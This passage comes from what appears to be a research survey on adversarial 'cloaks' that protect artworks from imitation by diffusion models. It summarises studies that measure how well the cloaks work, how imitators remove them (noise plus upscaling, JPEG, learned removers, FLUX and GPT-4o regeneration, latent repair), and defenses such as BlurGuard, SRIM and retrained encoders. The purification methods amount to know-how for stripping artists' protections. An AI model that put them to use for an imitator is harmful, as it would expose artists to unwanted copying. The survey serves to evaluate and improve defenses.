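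The benchmark also shows the problem with BRISQUE. Imitations of paintings protected with AdvDM scored better on BRISQUE than imitations of clean paintings, but CLIP-IQA showed a large loss of quality. MetaCloak did more damage than Mist or PhotoGuard as measured by CLIP-IQA, but less as measured by FID.

### Why some artworks are harder to protect

An artist can't tell from a cloak's average effect how well it will protect a particular painting. When Ahn and colleagues applied the PhotoGuard cloak to 20 artworks, its effect varied widely, and it made no difference for some of them.

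Kang and colleagues studied this variation on a much larger scale in November 2026. They took 300 artworks, from historical paintings to modern digital art, and cloaked each in 54 ways, combining six methods with nine budgets from 2 to 18 brightness steps. The methods were AdvDM, PhotoGuard, ACE, SDS(-), StyleGuard and the method from *StyleProtect* (2025). They trained a separate LoRA on Stable Diffusion 2.1 for each cloaked picture and generated 20 pictures.

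A raw CSD score depends on how close an unmodified model already comes to a style, and on how well it can learn the rest. Kang and colleagues therefore converted it to a protection score:

s = (S_o − S_p) / (S_o − S_b)

- S_o is the average style similarity when the model trains on the original artwork.
- S_p is the similarity when it trains on the protected copy.
- S_b is the similarity for the base model, which has not trained on the artwork at all.

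Negative protection scores count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. Suppose the base model has a similarity score of 0.10, training on the original raises it to 0.50, and training on the cloaked copy raises it only to 0.30. The protection score is then 0.5, because the cloak prevented half the gain in similarity.

Some variation in protection scores is unavoidable because two training runs on the same picture use different random noise. But their standard deviation was 1.6 to 1.9 times as large between artworks as between repeated runs. Most of the difference between artworks remained when the cloaks were equally visible. Two artworks with similar texture and LPIPS had protection scores of 0.95 and 0.02 under SDS(-).

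Artworks that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. After the average effect of each combination was removed, a single difficulty rating for each artwork could explain about half of the remaining variation in protection across all 54 combinations.

Artworks with complex texture are harder to protect. On average, the protection score was 0.17 lower for the quarter of artworks with the most complex texture than for the quarter with the simplest. However, the cloak is more visible on simple artworks. A collection with more flat designs and digital art was also harder to protect than expected from its texture.

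Hönig and colleagues noticed that protection seemed strongest for artists whom the model imitated badly even when trained on their unaltered work. This can't explain much of the variation in the larger study, because the protection score already accounts for how much the model learns from the original. The artworks that the model learned least from were also never the easiest to protect.

Some of the difficulty may come from a poor match between the artwork and the cloak. In examples from *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models*, a target image with little repetition protected simple pictures but failed on complex ones, and a highly repetitive target did the reverse. Adapting the cloak to each artwork could therefore improve protection.

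### How PATINA chooses a cloak

An artist could find the best cloak by trying all 54 combinations and training a model on each result, but this would take about as much computing as 72 training runs. PATINA, the tool that Kang and colleagues developed, replaces these runs with predictions from one trial:

1. It measures the artwork's texture, colours and fine detail, and how the public autoencoder and denoiser respond to it.
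2. It makes a trial cloak with 50 steps of AdvDM and a budget of 8, and records how the calculation progresses.
3. It runs unmodified models on the trial picture. In one of the most informative tests, it adds some noise to the picture, lets the denoiser remove it and checks how much of the style remains.
4. A small statistical model uses these measurements to predict the protection score for every method and budget.
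5. PATINA picks the smallest budget at which some method should reach the chosen level of protection. If several methods qualify at that budget, it takes the one with the highest predicted score.

The procedure takes about 28% as much computation as one training run, not counting the final cloak. The trial works because an artwork that is hard to protect with one method tends to be hard to protect with the others, so its response to AdvDM helps predict its response to them. If PATINA predicts that no combination will be strong enough, it warns the artist before the work goes online.

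To set a 50% protection threshold, five people compared imitations of clean and cloaked artworks at different protection scores. Each chose the score at which about half of the imitations of cloaked work had lost the style or were too distorted to use. For CSD, their choices ranged from 0.35 to 0.60, and the median, 0.40, became the threshold. An artwork that reaches it is still far from safe, because roughly half of the imitations may succeed and an imitator can keep the best ones.

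Kang and colleagues tested PATINA on 100 artworks, using predictions from models that had not trained on those artworks. In the next table, every strategy has an average LPIPS of 0.15. The table also lists how many training runs each strategy needs.

| Strategy | Below threshold, CSD | Below threshold, CLIP-IQA | Hardest quarter below threshold, CSD | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same method and budget for all | 17.8% | 10.1% | 48.4% | 0 |
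| Same method, equal LPIPS limit | 7.6% | 6.1% | 9.9% | 0.67–2.67 |
| PATINA | 3.8% | 4.3% | 3.0% | 0.28 |
| Trying all 54 combinations | 1.4% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 71.7 |

PATINA helped most with the artworks that were hardest to protect. It gave them larger budgets and gave easier ones fainter cloaks. But a much simpler rule, which makes each artwork's cloak as strong as the same LPIPS limit for all allows, achieved nearly three quarters of PATINA's overall improvement on CSD. A large part of the problem with a fixed budget is therefore that it makes some cloaks much more visible than others.

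The choice of measure still matters, because a cloak that ruins the quality of an imitation may leave much of the style intact. When PATINA chose cloaks by their predicted effect on CSD, 96.2% of artworks reached the CSD threshold but only 74.9% reached the CLIP-IQA threshold. When it chose them by their predicted effect on CLIP-IQA, 95.7% reached the CLIP-IQA threshold but only 56.3% reached the CSD threshold.

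The stricter 80% threshold, at which about four in five imitations fail, was much harder to reach. At an average LPIPS of 0.20, 22.8% of artworks still fell short on CSD using PATINA, compared with 34.5% using a single setting. All these figures are for an imitator who trains on the cloaked file without trying to clean it.

### Why the two November studies rank cloaks differently

AdvDM ranked near the bottom in the comparison by Park and colleagues. But when Kang and colleagues searched for the best single setting for all artworks, judged by CSD at an average LPIPS of 0.15, they most often selected AdvDM with a budget of 6. SDS(-) ranked in the middle in the first study but last among the six methods in the second. The two studies share three authors, so different laboratories do not explain the changes in ranking.

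| | Park and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
| Pictures in each training run | Four by one artist | One |
| Budget | 12 | 2 to 18 |
| Basis for comparison | Average CSD | Share of artworks that reach a threshold |

AdvDM may protect artwork much less well when a model trains on four pictures instead of one, because its scattered errors may partly cancel out across the four. PhotoGuard and Mist pull every picture towards the same target, so their protection should weaken less. However, neither study changed only the number of pictures, so this explanation is untested.

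The ranking of methods can also depend on how the results are summarised. A method that protects a few artworks extremely well may have a good average, while one that protects nearly all of them moderately well may bring more of them above a threshold. A fixed perturbation budget can also favour methods whose changes are more visible, which a limit on LPIPS would penalise.

Even small changes to the training program can affect how well a cloak protects. Hönig and colleagues found that Glaze protected much less well when they replaced its developers' training script with another widely used one. An artist may therefore be better off with a cloak that works reasonably well in many set-ups than with the one that does best in a single comparison.

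## Removing a cloak before training

Most of the protection scores so far are for imitators who train on the file exactly as the artist posted it. An imitator can also purify the file first, which succeeds if the processing removes the cloak's effect on the model and preserves the style.

### Why ordinary processing can remove a cloak

Much of a style lies in large or recurring features of a picture, such as its palette, shapes and the direction of its brushstrokes. A cloak consists of small changes computed for particular networks, and its effect often depends on exact relationships between neighbouring pixels. Processing the image can disturb those relationships while leaving the style recognisable.

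Shrinking a picture can remove a cloak that changes neighboring pixels in opposite directions. If a cloak changes four pixels in a row by +8, −8, +8 and −8 brightness steps, a program that halves the picture's width by averaging pixels in pairs reduces both pairs of changes to 0. Changes of +8, +8, −8 and −8 would survive, because they average to +8 and −8. A brushstroke many pixels wide also survives.

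A cloak computed at a picture's full size is often close to random from one pixel to the next, so shrinking the picture weakens it. When each side shrinks by a factor s, each new pixel averages about s² old ones. Averaging n independent changes divides their typical size by √n, so the cloak's typical size falls to 1/s and its energy, the average squared change, falls to 1/s². Halving each side leaves about a quarter of the energy. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on two-megapixel photographs in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*. At full size, the cloak changed an AI edit by 0.157 on the LPIPS scale. The change fell to 0.077 when each side shrank to half its length and to 0.044 when each shrank to a third.

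JPEG compression also weakens a cloak because it stores fine detail less precisely than broad areas of colour. Added noise hides the cloak's pattern among random changes, and a model that then removes the noise tends to remove the cloak too. Regeneration uses an image generator to rebuild the whole picture. The generator has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it restores brushstrokes more readily than a cloak's pattern, which they almost never contain. Regeneration can also lose real detail, such as fine hatching or the grain of the paper, which leaves an imitator with a poorer copy of the style.

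### Three tools and ten artists

Hönig and colleagues ran the best-known test of removal. They cloaked work by five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, and assumed that the imitator could find no uncloaked work at all. For each artist, they retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 cloaked pictures, either as they were or after one of four kinds of purification:

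- **Gaussian noising** only adds random noise.
- **DiffPure** adds noise and has a diffusion model remove it.
- **Noisy Upscaling** adds noise and then applies a model built to enlarge low-quality pictures.
- **IMPRESS++** extends an earlier method, IMPRESS, which searches for a nearby picture that the autoencoder can reproduce faithfully. It needs access to the generator's weights.

Online workers again compared each imitation with one made from uncloaked work. A preference rate of 50% would mean that purification had completely undone the cloak. With Noisy Upscaling, the median preference rate across artists was above 40% for all three tools. IMPRESS++, the most complex method, did not perform significantly better than the simpler ones.

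The developers of Glaze and Mist had already tested similar methods and reported that their cloaks withstood them. The cloaks looked robust partly because these tests used weak versions of the attacks. Glaze's developers compressed the pictures before enlarging them, and Hönig and colleagues found that the enlarging model magnified the compression artefacts. Adding noise instead of compressing the pictures made the method much more effective, because the model's training had included noisy pictures. Mist's developers ran DiffPure with an outdated, low-resolution model.

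Glaze's developers had also criticised the original IMPRESS study for relying on automated measures, and objected that purification did little for artists whom the generator did not already know. The second objection does not seem to apply to Noisy Upscaling, which succeeded about equally often for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), although five artists per group is a small sample.

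An imitator can also try several methods and keep the best result. When Hönig and colleagues used the judges' preferences to choose the best of the four methods' results for each picture, the purified imitations did better than those from uncloaked work. This comparison favors the imitator, because there was only one attempt per picture for uncloaked work.

In some comparisons, all five judges preferred the imitation of uncloaked work. Hönig and colleagues found that in these cases the model had often failed to capture the style even from uncloaked work. Purification had still removed the visible distortion.

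They conclude that cloaks cannot reliably protect artists, and that imitations made with their best methods are, on average, indistinguishable from imitations of unprotected work. The evidence supports the first conclusion well for these versions of the tools. The second is slightly too strong for any single method, because a rate of 40% to 43% suggests that a little protection remained.

### Learning to subtract a cloak

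Anyone who can download a cloaking tool can run it on their own pictures and obtain thousands of pairs, each with a clean and a cloaked copy. LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2025, trains an autoencoder on such pairs. Its output is an estimate of the cloak alone, δ̂, which the program subtracts from the posted picture x̃:

x_clean = x̃ − δ̂

LightShed also measures the entropy of the estimate, roughly how unpredictable its values are, to detect whether the picture has a cloak.

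In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) offer an explanation of why a cloak can be removed. They found that the changes made by Glaze and Nightshade have low entropy and closely follow the picture's content. A network can learn these patterns from examples and then predict the cloak on a picture it has never seen. Applying the two tools one after the other, as Nightshade's developers recommend, made the changes easier to detect.

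An image and the encoder largely determine which changes strongly affect the image's latent, so an effective cloak is likely to be at least partly predictable. A more random cloak would be harder to predict but less effective, because random changes barely affect the latent.

### Ordinary image-to-image models

By 2026, an imitator no longer needed a specialised tool to remove a cloak. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used general models that alter a picture according to a written instruction, without adapting them to any kind of protection. They tested these models in eight case studies on watermarks, cloaks for faces and Mist.

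In the test closest to an artist's situation, Pleimling and colleagues used 19 Van Gogh paintings with a Mist cloak to compare the image model FLUX with INSIGHT, a specialised purification method from 2024. INSIGHT uses a camera photograph of the cloaked picture as a guide to what a human viewer sees. After each kind of purification, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DreamBooth, generated 1,000 pictures and had CLIP classify each as one of 40 painting styles.

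| Training pictures | Van Gogh's style ranked first | In the top three | BRISQUE of generated pictures | Structural similarity of training pictures to originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist cloak, not purified | 0.0% | 1.3% | 60.9 | 0.81 |
| Purified with INSIGHT | 0.7% | 48.2% | 29.2 | 0.39 |
| Purified with FLUX | 4.1% | 74.6% | 22.7 | 0.43 |

Surprisingly, the model learned far more of the style from the purified paintings than from the cloaked ones, even though the purified paintings were much less like the originals by the measure in the last column. A purifier only has to produce a picture that a model can learn from, even if it differs from the original.

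The 74.6% is hard to interpret. Pleimling and colleagues give no figure for uncloaked paintings, so it is unclear how much of the cloak's effect FLUX removed. The category counted as correct was Post-Impressionism, which is much broader than Van Gogh's style, and CLIP rarely ranked it first even after purification. Stable Diffusion can also already imitate Van Gogh well without further training.

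Pleimling and colleagues ran two further studies with human judges, but used pictures of cats rather than art. They made 20 sets of five photographs, cloaked them with Mist and ran textual inversion. In the first study, 15 participants compared pictures generated from clean photographs with ones generated from cloaked or purified photographs. In the second, six participants compared purification by GPT-4o with Noisy Upscaling and LightShed.

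The results from clean and Mist-cloaked photographs did not differ significantly, except that the Mist results looked noisier in every pair. Because the cloak had no other clear effect, a good result after purification is weak evidence that the purifier removed it. The comparison used only 20 pairs, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Cats are also an easy subject because the model can already draw them.

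Participants preferred the results from clean photographs to those from LightShed-treated ones on every question, and Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist. But on most questions, Mist pictures that had not been through LightShed did about as well as clean ones, so LightShed may itself have damaged the photographs. Pleimling and colleagues had also reduced its output from 512 to 256 pixels per side. Their result suggests that a learned remover can be sensitive to such changes, but it does not show how well LightShed works in its intended set-up or against Glaze and Nightshade.

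Participants judged GPT-4o's versions more realistic overall than the clean photographs, favouring the clean version in only 18% of pairs. GPT-4o had evidently improved the photographs as well as cleaning them. With an illustration, the same tendency could replace some of the artist's style with the model's own, though the study did not test this.

### What remains after strong purification

The most detailed results for individual artworks come from the PATINA study, in which Kang and colleagues also applied Noisy Upscaling before training. They used a budget of 18 brightness steps, the strongest in their study, and counted an artwork as protected if it reached the 50% threshold, where about half of the imitations fail. The best single method, applied to all artworks, protected 54% of them as measured by CSD, 47% by a second measure of style and 55% by CLIP-IQA.

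About half of the artworks thus kept a useful amount of protection, which is more than the results of Hönig and colleagues might suggest. The two tests differ in that Kang and colleagues could choose among six methods, trained each model on a single picture and used automated measures. Their score compares the result with that of training on the original artwork, so it may also count damage from the upscaling as protection. Many artists would also find a cloak this strong too visible.

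PATINA can partly predict which artworks will fall short of the threshold. With CSD as the measure, it predicted that 48% of the artworks would fall short whatever the method. Only 33% of these reached the threshold, compared with 74% of the others. An artist could hold back the artworks it flags, but about a quarter of the rest would still fall short.

JPEG compression did much less harm. When PATINA took the compression into account and the average LPIPS was at most 0.20, 82% of artworks reached the CSD threshold, and PATINA issued warnings for fewer than 3%. Compression removes faint cloaks first, and PATINA normally applies faint cloaks to artworks that are easy to protect. PATINA therefore has to account for the right purification in advance, and the artist can only guess which one will be used.

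### Repairing the latent or switching models

Two other studies from 2026 exploit specific weaknesses of cloaks. *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the mismatch that a cloak creates between a picture and its latent. A clean photograph of a face comes back from the autoencoder almost unchanged, with an average LPIPS of 0.03, compared with 0.12 for one with an AdvDM cloak. An imitator can measure this difference without the uncloaked original, much as an auditor can use reconstruction loss to look for disguises.

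The method works on the latent in two stages. The first stage adjusts the latent until it decodes to something close to the posted picture and the denoiser can easily predict noise added to the latent. This removes much of the cloak but also blurs detail. The second stage restores detail by limiting how far the decoded picture may differ from the posted one.

On faces cloaked with Anti-DreamBooth, the two-stage method lowered the FID of the generated pictures from 364 to 168, slightly better than the 172 for uncloaked faces. Adding noise alone lowered it to 187. AdvDM was harder to undo, as the generated faces' likeness to the real person rose only from 0.25 to 0.37, compared with 0.47 for uncloaked photographs. Xu and colleagues tested faces, cats and sheep but no artworks, and their method needs the generator's weights, which are public for open models.

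In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) exploit the fact that a cloak computed for one model often has little effect on another. Their purifier, EditorClean, uses a version of FLUX, whose denoiser has a different architecture from that of the older Stable Diffusion models. They trained it to remove ordinary noise from about 2,000 public pictures, none of them cloaked. Once EditorClean has rebuilt a picture without the cloak, the imitator can use the clean file with any model.

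The tests mainly covered photo editing, but one experiment used textual inversion on works by three artists, with a budget of 8. The table gives the share of generated pictures in which CLIP recognised the right genre.

| Cloak | Not purified | JPEG compression | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 100% | 98.7% |
| AdvDM | 9.0% | 66.0% | 99.7% |
| Mist | 0.7% | 90.3% | 99.3% |
| PhotoGuard | 12.3% | 92.3% | 97.7% |
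| SDS | 16.7% | 64.7% | 99.7% |

JPEG compression alone restored the genre in more than 90% of pictures cloaked with Mist or PhotoGuard, and it takes a fraction of a second, though Zhao and colleagues describe its gains as limited. EditorClean's high figures also measure genre, but a picture can belong to the right genre without looking like a particular artist's work.

### The artist protects once

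These results support Hönig and colleagues' more general argument against all cloaks. The artist has to choose a cloak before posting a picture, but the imitator can download the file and decide later how to attack it. The cloak has to withstand every purification method anyone may try, because the imitator needs only one that works. If a better cloak appears, the artist can replace the file on their own website, but copies in web archives or on other people's computers keep the old cloak, whose protection can weaken over time but not improve.

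Newer general image models can be better at removing cloaks. When Pleimling and colleagues tested a cloak that protects faces, they recovered the person's identity in 63% of pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in 78% with the newer Stable Diffusion 3. The newer model was not always better, though, as SDXL removed two kinds of watermark more thoroughly than the newer FLUX.

Hönig and colleagues add that a weak cloak can leave artists worse off than no cloak if they trust it and post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The cloak also makes the posted picture look slightly worse.

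The argument would fail if a cloak could withstand every possible purifier. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect purifier, which examines all pictures within a small distance of the posted one and returns the most natural. The original is among them, because the cloak is small. If the original is more natural than its cloaked version, the purifier can recover it or something equally clean. A permanent cloak would therefore have to turn the artwork into a different picture that is at least as natural, looks the same to people and still misleads a model. Nobody has shown that such cloaks exist for artworks in general. But real purifiers are far from perfect, so a cloak that comes closer to this ideal could last longer.

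### Updating the cloak

Hönig and colleagues told the developers about their results before publication. Version 2.0 of Glaze and a new version of Mist, which came out after the survey, did not stop the attacks either. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, and Hönig and colleagues accept that it protects against the specific methods they described.

The update does nothing for pictures already online, and a later attack could target the new version. It may still be worth having for artists whose style keeps changing, because imitations of their recent work would harm them most, and they can apply the latest cloak to that work. It helps much less when an artist has a large, consistent body of older work online.

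### Cloaks that look less like noise

Most cloaks add far more fine detail than an ordinary picture contains. BlurGuard reduces this detail by dividing the picture into regions, such as a face and the sky behind it, and blurring the cloak by a different amount in each. The amounts are set so that the cloaked picture has nearly the same balance of fine and coarse detail as the original. The remaining changes are broader, so compression and regeneration are less likely to remove them.

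Kim and colleagues tested the cloak on AI edits of 80 photographs. They applied seven kinds of purification to each cloaked photograph and counted only the result that was best for the attacker. A higher FID means the cloak disrupted the edits more.

| Cloak | FID before purification | FID after the best purification | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 255.6 | 98.3 | 38.5% |
| Mist | 233.7 | 91.0 | 38.9% |
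| PhotoGuard | 202.0 | 92.2 | 45.6% |
| SDS | 189.0 | 91.5 | 48.4% |
| BlurGuard | 116.2 | 107.9 | 92.9% |

The share of its effect that BlurGuard keeps after purification overstates its strength, because the effect is much weaker to begin with. After purification, its lead over AdvDM is only about 10%. Combining it with Mist gave a stronger result, with an FID of 137.9 after purification, compared with 91.0 for Mist alone. BlurGuard's changes were also less visible than those of the other cloaks tested here. The tests covered photo editing and did not measure how well the method protects an artist's style from personalisation.

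A test of a watermark called VINE supports the general idea that broad patterns can withstand regeneration, but it also shows that they can be vulnerable to cropping, a simpler change. VINE hides its signal mainly in broad patterns, and after Pleimling and colleagues regenerated the pictures with FLUX, a detector still found it in 88% of them. But the signal was concentrated near the edges, and after they cropped away less than 1% of each picture, the detector found it in only 7%.

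### Cloaks that survive resizing

Guo and colleagues address resizing with SRIM, a method for people who post large photographs. Before encoding such a photograph, an editing program shrinks it by a factor the owner does not know. For a 12-megapixel photograph, that factor might be anywhere from 1.7 to about 7 on each side.

One common solution is to compute the cloak on copies shrunk by random factors. This maximises the average protection but can leave the cloak weak at the extremes. When Guo and colleagues tried it, the cloak changed the edits by 0.47 to 0.52 on the LPIPS scale over much of the range, but by only 0.38 at the strongest reduction. SRIM tracks how well the cloak works at several sizes and uses most of its steps on the sizes where it is weakest. It takes no more computation than averaging because each step still processes a single shrunken copy.

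On the FLUX.2 editors, SRIM at its weakest size caused 2.3 to 2.4 times as much disruption as the strongest earlier cloak. It also did better than earlier methods with a quarter of their budget, and it remained the strongest after purification. Guo and colleagues tested SRIM on photo editing, not on personalisation, but the approach could plausibly help artists because personalisation programs usually resize their training pictures too. Posting a small copy of an artwork should also help, since the imitator's program then shrinks it less.

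### Training against purification

A program can also include purification when it calculates the cloak. This helped MetaCloak and the protective diffusion model (PDM) withstand changes such as blurring and compression.

It is harder to design a protection that survives regeneration. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with two protections by adding an image model to the calculation, so that each round accounted for the purifier. The first was a cloak that protects faces, and only three of 17 pictures resisted purification. The second was SIREN, which marks pictures so that an artist can later recognise the output of a model trained on them. Its detection rate still fell from 99% to zero. In both cases the calculation stopped making progress once it included the image model. Neither protection is designed to prevent style imitation, and two failures do not prove that the approach is hopeless,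 but there has been no comparable success in protecting an artist's style.

### Detecting tampering

Anti-tamper protection is meant to reveal purification rather than survive it. The artist adds a second, fragile signal to the cloaked picture, and purification that removes the cloak also damages this signal. A company that offers personalisation can then check uploaded pictures and refuse any whose signal is damaged.

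The fragility that makes a cloak easy to remove is useful here because damage to the signal can reveal tampering. But the check protects an artist only if the imitator uses a service that performs it, and anyone who trains an open model on their own computer can skip it. Social media sites also resize and compress pictures, which could damage the signal even when nobody is trying to remove it. The company running the check also needs a way to know which pictures should carry a signal, or it could mistake a purified picture for one that was never protected.

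SIREN's mark is meant to reappear in the pictures a model generates, so it does not depend on a check before training. After purification with FLUX, however, its detection rate fell from 100% to 1.6%. Zhao and colleagues recommend combining cloaks with records of where a picture came from and with enforcement by online platforms, neither of which depends on changes to the pixels.

### Raising the imitator's cost

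A removable cloak may still be useful if removing it takes enough effort. Salman and colleagues presented PhotoGuard as a way to make misuse harder rather than impossible.

The time needed to remove cloaks depends on the number of pictures. EditorClean takes about a minute per picture on a consumer graphics processor. Someone who wants to imitate one illustrator from 18 pictures would wait less than 20 minutes. A developer who used it to purify 400 million training pictures would need about 760 years of processor time, spread over many machines. The developer could reduce this by first detecting which pictures carry a cloak, or by relying on compression and resizing, which take almost no processor time.

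Cloaks are therefore most effective against people who do not know about purification or do not bother with it. They add the least work for a determined imitator who wants one particular artist's style, which is the kind of person Glaze was designed to stop.

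## Whether disguises and cloaks work on newer image generators

Most of the experiments described so far used Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or 2.1. Even in November 2026, neither Park and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues tested anything newer than SDXL, which has the same basic design. Many current generators have a different encoder and use a transformer instead of the U-Net. Some can also copy a subject or style from a single reference picture without any training.

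### Encoders with larger latents

*Copying as Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) describes the encoders of two recent image editors. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, FLUX.1 Kontext's encoder keeps 16 numbers at each of 64 × 64 positions, or 65,536 in total, four times as many as Stable Diffusion's. FIBO Edit uses a video generator's encoder, which keeps 48 numbers at each of 32 × 32 positions, or 49,152 in total.

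By the rough count used earlier, the FLUX encoder still leaves 720,896 independent ways to change a picture without changing its latent. A larger latent therefore doesn't rule out disguises, but it probably makes them harder to compute because the encoder discards less information. These are inferences, since nobody appears to have published a disguise for an encoder newer than the one Lu and colleagues used.

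There is more evidence on encoder cloaks. An editor takes a picture and a written instruction, and reads the picture through an encoder. The PhotoGuard cloak alters a picture so that its latent, the encoder's output, moves towards that of a grey image. Abdel Magid and colleagues recomputed this cloak for the editors' own encoders, as did Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) in *VETO*. An AI model judged whether each edit followed the instruction, preserved the subject and looked convincing.

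| Editor | Study | Budget | Successful edits, no cloak | Successful edits, PhotoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | Grebe and colleagues | 12 | 81% | 12% |
| FIBO Edit | Grebe and colleagues | 32 | 58% | 32% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | Abdel Magid and colleagues | 12 | 82% | 80% |
| FIBO Edit | Abdel Magid and colleagues | 12 | 81% | 82% |

Encoder matching clearly worked on FLUX.2. It did almost nothing to stop edits on FLUX.1 Kontext, though it lowered the likeness between the original and edited faces in full-body pictures from 0.78 to 0.57. On FIBO Edit it helped only with a very visible budget of 32 brightness steps. The studies also used different pictures, instructions and judges, so the encoders may not explain the whole difference.

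An artist whose cloaked work is already online needs the old cloak to work on new encoders. Kim and colleagues computed cloaks for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, where BlurGuard did better than PhotoGuard on every measure. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which cloaks made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 visibly damaged faces and art generated by Stable Diffusion 3.

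Disguises are less likely to transfer because they have to match a latent. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* found that an attack on AI-image detectors, which worked across three autoencoders, was more effective when it targeted the decoded pixels than when it targeted the latent. However, the maker of a disguise can recompute it for a new encoder.

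### An encoder retrained to resist small changes

A developer can also make an existing encoder harder to mislead. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* does this with a method called SRL-VAE, which retrains Stable Diffusion's encoder and leaves the decoder alone. Each round of training has two steps:

1. The program looks for a change of at most 8 brightness steps that makes a picture x come back from the autoencoder as unlike the original as possible. The changed picture is x_adv.
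2. It adjusts the encoder so that x_adv comes back looking like x.

The second step minimises

w·‖Enc(x) − Enc₀(x)‖² + ‖Dec(Enc(x_adv)) − x‖² + λ·LPIPS(Dec(Enc(x_adv)), x)

where Enc₀ is the original encoder, and w and λ are weights. The first term, simplified here, keeps the latents of clean pictures close to their old values, so an existing denoiser still works with the new encoder. A smaller w makes the encoder more resistant but less compatible. The retraining used 100,000 pictures and took about seven hours on four graphics processors.

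The paper then edited 100 cloaked pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using each encoder in turn. FID here measures the distance between edits of the cloaked pictures and edits of the originals, so a lower value means the cloak had less effect.

| Cloak | FID, standard encoder | FID, retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221 | 68 |
| Mist | 146 | 61 |
| Glaze | 86 | 57 |

PhotoGuard's budget was 16, twice the largest change used to train the encoder. The retraining did little harm to image quality. On one standard set of clean photographs, PSNR after encoding and decoding rose from 23.7 to 24.5, while LPIPS got slightly worse, from 0.14 to 0.15.

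This is a serious problem for encoder cloaks, because an imitator could switch encoders once instead of purifying every picture. But the test measured editing rather than personalisation. It also ran both encoders on the same cloaked files, so a cloak computed against the retrained encoder might work better.

SRL-VAE should also weaken disguises, although the paper does not test any. The retrained encoder has learned to treat a slightly altered bottle as a bottle, so it should give the disguise a latent close to the plain photograph's. However, a disguise can contain changes larger than 8 brightness steps, so some disguises might still work. The method would mainly help a company worried about collecting other people's disguises, because someone who trains on their own disguises can keep the encoder they were computed for.

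### Transformers in place of the U-Net

A diffusion transformer divides the latent into small patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token. In each of the network's successive blocks, every token takes in a weighted mix of information from the others. These weights, called attention, add up to 1 for each token.

A transformer also receives only latents, so switching to one should not affect a disguise. The switch should not change the latent shift that an encoder cloak causes either, though a transformer might respond to that shift differently.

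Cloaks that disrupt training depend more on the denoiser. FLUX and FIBO Edit also use a different training target, known as flow matching. The program mixes a clean latent z with noise ε to get z_t = (1 − t)z + tε, and the network v_θ learns to predict the difference between the noise and the clean latent:

L = E‖v_θ(z_t, t, c) − (ε − z)‖²

In newer image generators, the prediction error still determines the gradient, so a program can raise or redirect that error much as before. But a cloak computed from a U-Net's errors may not work well on a transformer, and the November 2026 studies personalised only U-Net models.

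Tests on editing suggest that raising a model's loss is less effective against transformers. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, used this method on several models with a budget of 16. The FID of the resulting edits rose from 45 to 226 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 131 to 220 for an early diffusion transformer. Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, found that raising the loss of FLUX.1 Kontext caused only mild blur and odd lighting, and the person remained recognisable. Abdel Magid and colleagues had more success with the same approach, reducing successful edits on that model from 82% to 47%.

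### Models that work directly in pixels

Disguises rely on an encoder, so they should not work on a model without one. If the denoiser trains directly on the pixels of a bottle photograph, it learns from the bottle. This follows from how such models work, but no experiment with disguises seems to have tested it.

Xue and Chen tested cloaks on three pixel-based models, designing each cloak to raise the model's own loss. With a budget of 16, the FID of the edits rose by 1 or 2 points, compared with 181 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They attribute the difference to Stable Diffusion's encoder, which can turn a small change in the pixels into one about ten times as large in the latent. A pixel-based denoiser receives the cloak at its original size, mixed with much stronger random noise that it has learned to remove.

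The test covered editing on three old models, so it doesn't show whether a cloak could spoil personalisation on a current pixel-based generator. Xue and Chen also used one of the three models to remove cloaks from pictures before giving them to a latent model.

### Generators that copy from a reference picture

FLUX.1 Kontext, FLUX.2, Step1X-Edit and FIBO Edit can all change a picture or put its subject in a new scene. They encode the reference picture once and process its tokens together with those of the instruction and the new picture. Attention carries details from the reference into the new picture. This doesn't change the model's weights, so there is no training for a cloak to disrupt.

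A disguise could also work on an editor if it matches the editor's encoder. The editor should then receive the hidden picture, even though its user sees a bottle. FIBO Edit complicates this because a separate model writes a description of the reference image, and would presumably describe the bottle. Nobody appears to have tried either case.

### DeContext

Shen and colleagues first blocked attention from the canvas to the reference while FLUX.1 Kontext was running, and the model generated a picture from the instruction alone. DeContext searches for a small change to the reference that has a similar effect. It lowers the average share of attention that canvas tokens give to the reference over 800 steps, each with an instruction drawn from a list of 60. It concentrates on the noisiest time steps and on the early and middle blocks, where the reference has the most influence.

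Shen and colleagues tested the method on 50 people from CelebA-HQ with the instruction "a photo of this person". On FLUX.1 Kontext, face likeness fell from 0.79 to 0.12. A detector still found a face in every picture, so the editor was producing recognizable faces that looked like other people. In a separate test on Step1X-Edit, likeness fell from 0.62 to 0.13. The method also worked on pictures of objects.

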